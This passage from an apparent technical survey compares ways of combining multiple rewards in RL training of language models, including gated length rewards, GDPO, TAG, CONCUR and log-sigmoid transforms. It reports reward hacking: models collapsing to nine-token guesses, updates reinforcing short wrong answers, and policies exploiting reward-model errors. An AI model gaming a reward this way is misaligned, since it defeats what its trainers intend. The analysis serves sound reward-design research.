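| Wrong, within limit | −0.9995 | – |
| Wrong, too long | −1.0015 | – |

In the mixed group, length has an effective weight of less than 0.001, and a correct response loses only 0.002 for exceeding the limit. In the group where every response is correct, it loses 2.31, as if length were the only reward. The same happens when every response is wrong, so the update reinforces short wrong answers. Raising the correctness coefficient to a million would shrink the 0.002 penalty further but wouldn't change the penalty in groups where the responses are all correct or all wrong.

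Within each group, GRPO therefore ranks responses lexicographically. But a lexicographic objective ranks whole policies, so a policy that became briefer but less accurate on any problem would rank lower. GRPO doesn't check for such losses, even though shortening responses on one problem can change the answers to others.

GDPO behaves differently because it divides by a standard deviation over the whole batch. If correctness varies in many of the batch's groups, that standard deviation is close to 1000, and length counts for about a thousandth even in groups where every response is correct.

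Using only the order of the rewards has the opposite effect. *GOPO* (2026) gives the best response to a prompt an advantage of +2 and the worst −2, and spaces the rest evenly between them. Suppose a designer applied this to 16 responses, half of them correct, with a continuous length reward. The shortest correct response would get +2, the longest correct one +0.13 and the shortest wrong one −0.13. Length would have almost as much influence as correctness, no matter how large the correctness coefficient was.

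### Paying for brevity only in correct answers

Liu and colleagues also gated the length reward in the running example, so that a response earns it only if it is correct and within 4,000 tokens. A short correct answer earns $1 + w$, a long correct answer earns 1, and a wrong answer earns 0 whatever its length. In groups where every response is wrong, short responses therefore no longer earn more than long ones.

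They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B with this reward at the same four length coefficients as before. The AIME results were:

| Length coefficient | Accuracy, GRPO | Over limit, GRPO | Accuracy, GDPO | Over limit, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.3% | 29.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 55.5% | 38.3% | 56.0% | 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 56.5% | 43.8% | 57.7% | 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 56.8% | 51.2% | 57.7% | 32.8% |

At a coefficient of 1, the gate raised GDPO's accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7% and the share of overlong responses from 0.2% to 12.3%. Before training, the model scored 55.4%, with 85.6% of its responses too long, so training with the gate removed most of the excess length with no apparent loss of accuracy. Some of the improvement over the ungated reward may come from longer responses. No ungated run had more than 5% of responses over the limit, so the two rewards can't be compared at equal lengths.

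The coefficient also became more useful. Its effect was steady under GRPO, as Liu and colleagues report. They describe it as steady under GDPO too, but there the over-limit rate on AIME jumped when the coefficient was lowered from 1 to 0.75 and then hardly changed with further reductions. On the easier MATH benchmark, the rate rose more evenly, from 1.4% to 2.8%, 3.1% and 5.1%.

They also write that the gate forces the model to maximize correctness first. This is true for comparisons between two responses, but not between two policies. Suppose one policy always writes short answers and is right 60% of the time, and another always writes long ones and is right 90% of the time. The short policy earns $0.6(1+w)$ and the long one earns 0.9, so the short policy earns more once the coefficient $w$ exceeds 0.5. So a gated reward still trades accuracy for brevity, at a rate that depends on the coefficient.

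### Gates that rarely open

A gate can fail if the policy rarely produces a response that passes it. Li, Woo and colleagues compared two designs on mathematics problems with a limit of 200 tokens. One is all-or-nothing and pays 1 only for a response that is both correct and short. The other, Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG), pays 0.5 for a correct answer and 1 for a correct short one. They trained Qwen3-4B with each:

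| Reward | Solved in at least one of 4 attempts | Average tokens | Correct and short |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 7.6% | 497 | 0.3% |
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 | 11.8% |
| Sum, equal coefficients | 22.0% | 9 | 20.7% |
| All-or-nothing | 21.9% | 9 | 20.5% |
| TAG | 58.1% | 175 | 33.2% |

The all-or-nothing reward led to the same nine-token guesses as the plain sum. Before training, only 0.3% of responses were both correct and short, so about 2% of groups of eight would have contained one. A bare guess is always short and sometimes right, so guessing was probably the easiest way to earn the reward. The model trained with TAG gave correct short answers more often, so guessing was not the best policy even under the all-or-nothing reward.

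TAG's brevity bonus was also rarely available at first, because the untrained model seldom answered correctly. But the model could earn half the reward for correctness alone, and as it improved, the bonus became available more often. The contrast suggests that a designer should leave the main reward ungated, although Li, Woo and colleagues didn't vary how often the gate opened while keeping everything else the same.

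They also propose choosing which reward to put first by training briefly on each one alone and picking the one that moves the policy least. They reason that an easily exploited reward pulls the policy towards responses it would almost never have given before. Correctness moved the policy least in every setting they tried, but a reward that barely moves the policy could still be a poor measure of what the designer wants.

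### A driving reward that any violation sets to zero

Girgis and colleagues tested a stricter gate in their driving experiments by using the benchmark's own score as the reward. This score multiplies four safety terms, each 0 or 1, by an average of progress, comfort and similar qualities. With this reward, GRPO lowered the first-stage score from 0.651 to 0.612, and PPO lowered it to 0.589. Three of the four weighted sums scored lower than either, while the constrained versions of both algorithms improved on the starting model.

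Girgis and colleagues blame the multiplication, which removes the learning signal whenever the car breaks any rule. A plan that leaves the road gets the same reward as one that leaves the road and hits another car, so fixing only one of the two violations doesn't increase the reward.

The gate was probably open too often for this to be the whole explanation. Before reinforcement learning, the model avoided at-fault collisions in 95.3% of first-stage test scenes, stayed in the drivable area in 78.9%, drove in the right direction in 97.8% and obeyed traffic lights in 99.3%, so it met all four requirements in between 71% and 79% of scenes. The training scenes were different, but the test scenes came from an especially difficult set, so the gate was probably open at least as often in training.

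Ties may have contributed more to the drop in score under GRPO. If all 16 plans for a scene are safe, their rewards differ only in progress, comfort and similar qualities, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies those differences. This would push the policy towards faster driving. The progress score did rise from 0.84 to 0.94, while the share of scenes without an at-fault collision fell from 95.3% to 89.7%. But PPO's score also fell, and PPO doesn't normalize within each scene. The experiments don't test either explanation.

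### When every response passes the gate

In *CONCUR*, Leng, Si and colleagues (2026) studied these ties directly. They trained models on mathematics, programming, instruction following and writing at once, with a gated length reward for each task. In one of their examples, all eight responses are correct and one has a lower length score than the rest. GDPO gives that response −2.47 before the batch step, whether its length score is lower by 0.01 or by 0.5. In a group with four wrong answers and four correct ones that earn the full length reward, each wrong answer gets −1.87. GDPO can therefore penalize a correct response for a trivial difference in length more than it penalizes a wrong answer in another group. Late in training, 16% of the mathematics groups used for updates contained only correct responses.

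Dropping the gated rewards on Qwen3-4B-Base raised the average mathematics score by 7.9 points but lowered the writing score by 5.3, partly because it also removed a useful gated reward for writing quality. Halving the coefficients of the gated rewards instead recovered far less of the mathematics score.

CONCUR standardizes each gated reward within the group, then adjusts the scores as little as possible so that a response with a higher main reward never gets a lower gated score and all responses with a perfect main reward get the same gated score. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the default version averaged 58.7 over 15 benchmarks, compared with 54.3 for GDPO, and the gains were similar on two other models.

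These benchmarks didn't measure brevity, and on mathematics CONCUR gives short correct answers no advantage over long ones. The length score on mathematics fell during training, so some of the improvement came from giving up brevity. A true lexicographic objective would use length to choose between equally correct answers. PAPO, an earlier method that still ranks correct responses by length, had the lowest mathematics score of the seven existing methods on all three models. Leng and colleagues also accept that their ordering rule is wrong when a designer would let a gated reward outweigh a small difference in the main one, which is the usual objection to strict priority.

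### Partial gates

Developers have recently gated many kinds of reward. *StructReward* (2026), which trains models to reason about images and text, gives 0.10 for correct format and 0.25 for a correct answer. It adds up to about 0.86 for matching reference steps, but only if the answer is correct. With this gate, a wrong answer gets at most 0.10 even if its steps are perfect, while a correct answer in the right format gets between 0.35 and about 1.21.

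Verma describes replacing a plain sum in training a search agent, which looks up information to answer questions. The main reward is $F_1$, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the answer matches a reference, and the new total is

$$F_1 + F_1 \cdot \text{sigmoid}(F_1) \cdot (\text{grounding} + \text{cost} + \text{redundancy} + \text{action penalty})$$

At $F_1 = 0$ the other terms have no effect, and at $F_1 = 1$ they are weighted at 73%. Verma reports that this worked where the sum had failed, but gives no figures. The formula needs care if some of the terms are negative, because a completely wrong answer receives no penalty from them. If the bracket fell below about −1.37, a perfect answer would earn less than a completely wrong one.

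When the main reward is 1 or 0, multiplying it by a length factor has the same effect as a gate. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* compares the two using continuous scores from a reward model, where a gate needs a threshold. At every threshold tested, the gate led to a lower task reward and overly short responses. Multiplication shortened responses while matching the task reward of ordinary GRPO. A possible reason is that, with a gate, a response scoring just above the threshold earns the full length reward, while one just below it earns none.

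### Making a sum behave like "and"

A designer can also keep the addition and transform each reward first. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, did this for reward models trained on people's choices between responses. In such a model, the difference between two scores gives the log-odds that a person prefers one response to the other. They call a response good on some quality if people would prefer it to a reference response, and replace its score $r$ with the log of the probability that it is good:

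$$u = \log \text{sigmoid}(r - r_{\text{ref}})$$

Adding the logs of probabilities gives the log of their product. If the judgements on different qualities are independent, this sum is the log of the probability that the response is good on all of them.

Suppose one response has a 90% chance of being good on each of two qualities, and another has a 45% chance on one and a 99% chance on the other. Their untransformed scores add up to the same total. But the probability of being good on both qualities is 81% for the balanced response and about 45% for the uneven one. With a KL coefficient of 1, the transformed sum multiplies the odds of the balanced response relative to the uneven one by 1.8.

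Wang and colleagues trained a language model with PPO to be helpful and harmless, and compared the transformed sum with the best of nine weighted sums. They counted a response as a win if it beat the original model's median on both qualities. Training on the transformed sum produced more wins at every distance from the original model that they compared. Its advantage was largest at large distances, where the model trained on the weighted sum increasingly exploited errors in the reward models.

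Wang and colleagues add the transformed rewards without coefficients, but the designer still has to tune the reference values, which play a similar role. Lowering the reference for harmlessness makes that reward level off sooner, which shifts training towards helpfulness. The best weighted sum had put 60% of the weight on helpfulness, so Wang and colleagues raised the helpfulness reference from the median of the original model's scores to the 75th percentile. A reference value is easier to judge than a coefficient because it describes a response that is good enough. If it is too low, training stops improving the scored quality early, and if it is too high, the transformed reward behaves almost like the original score.
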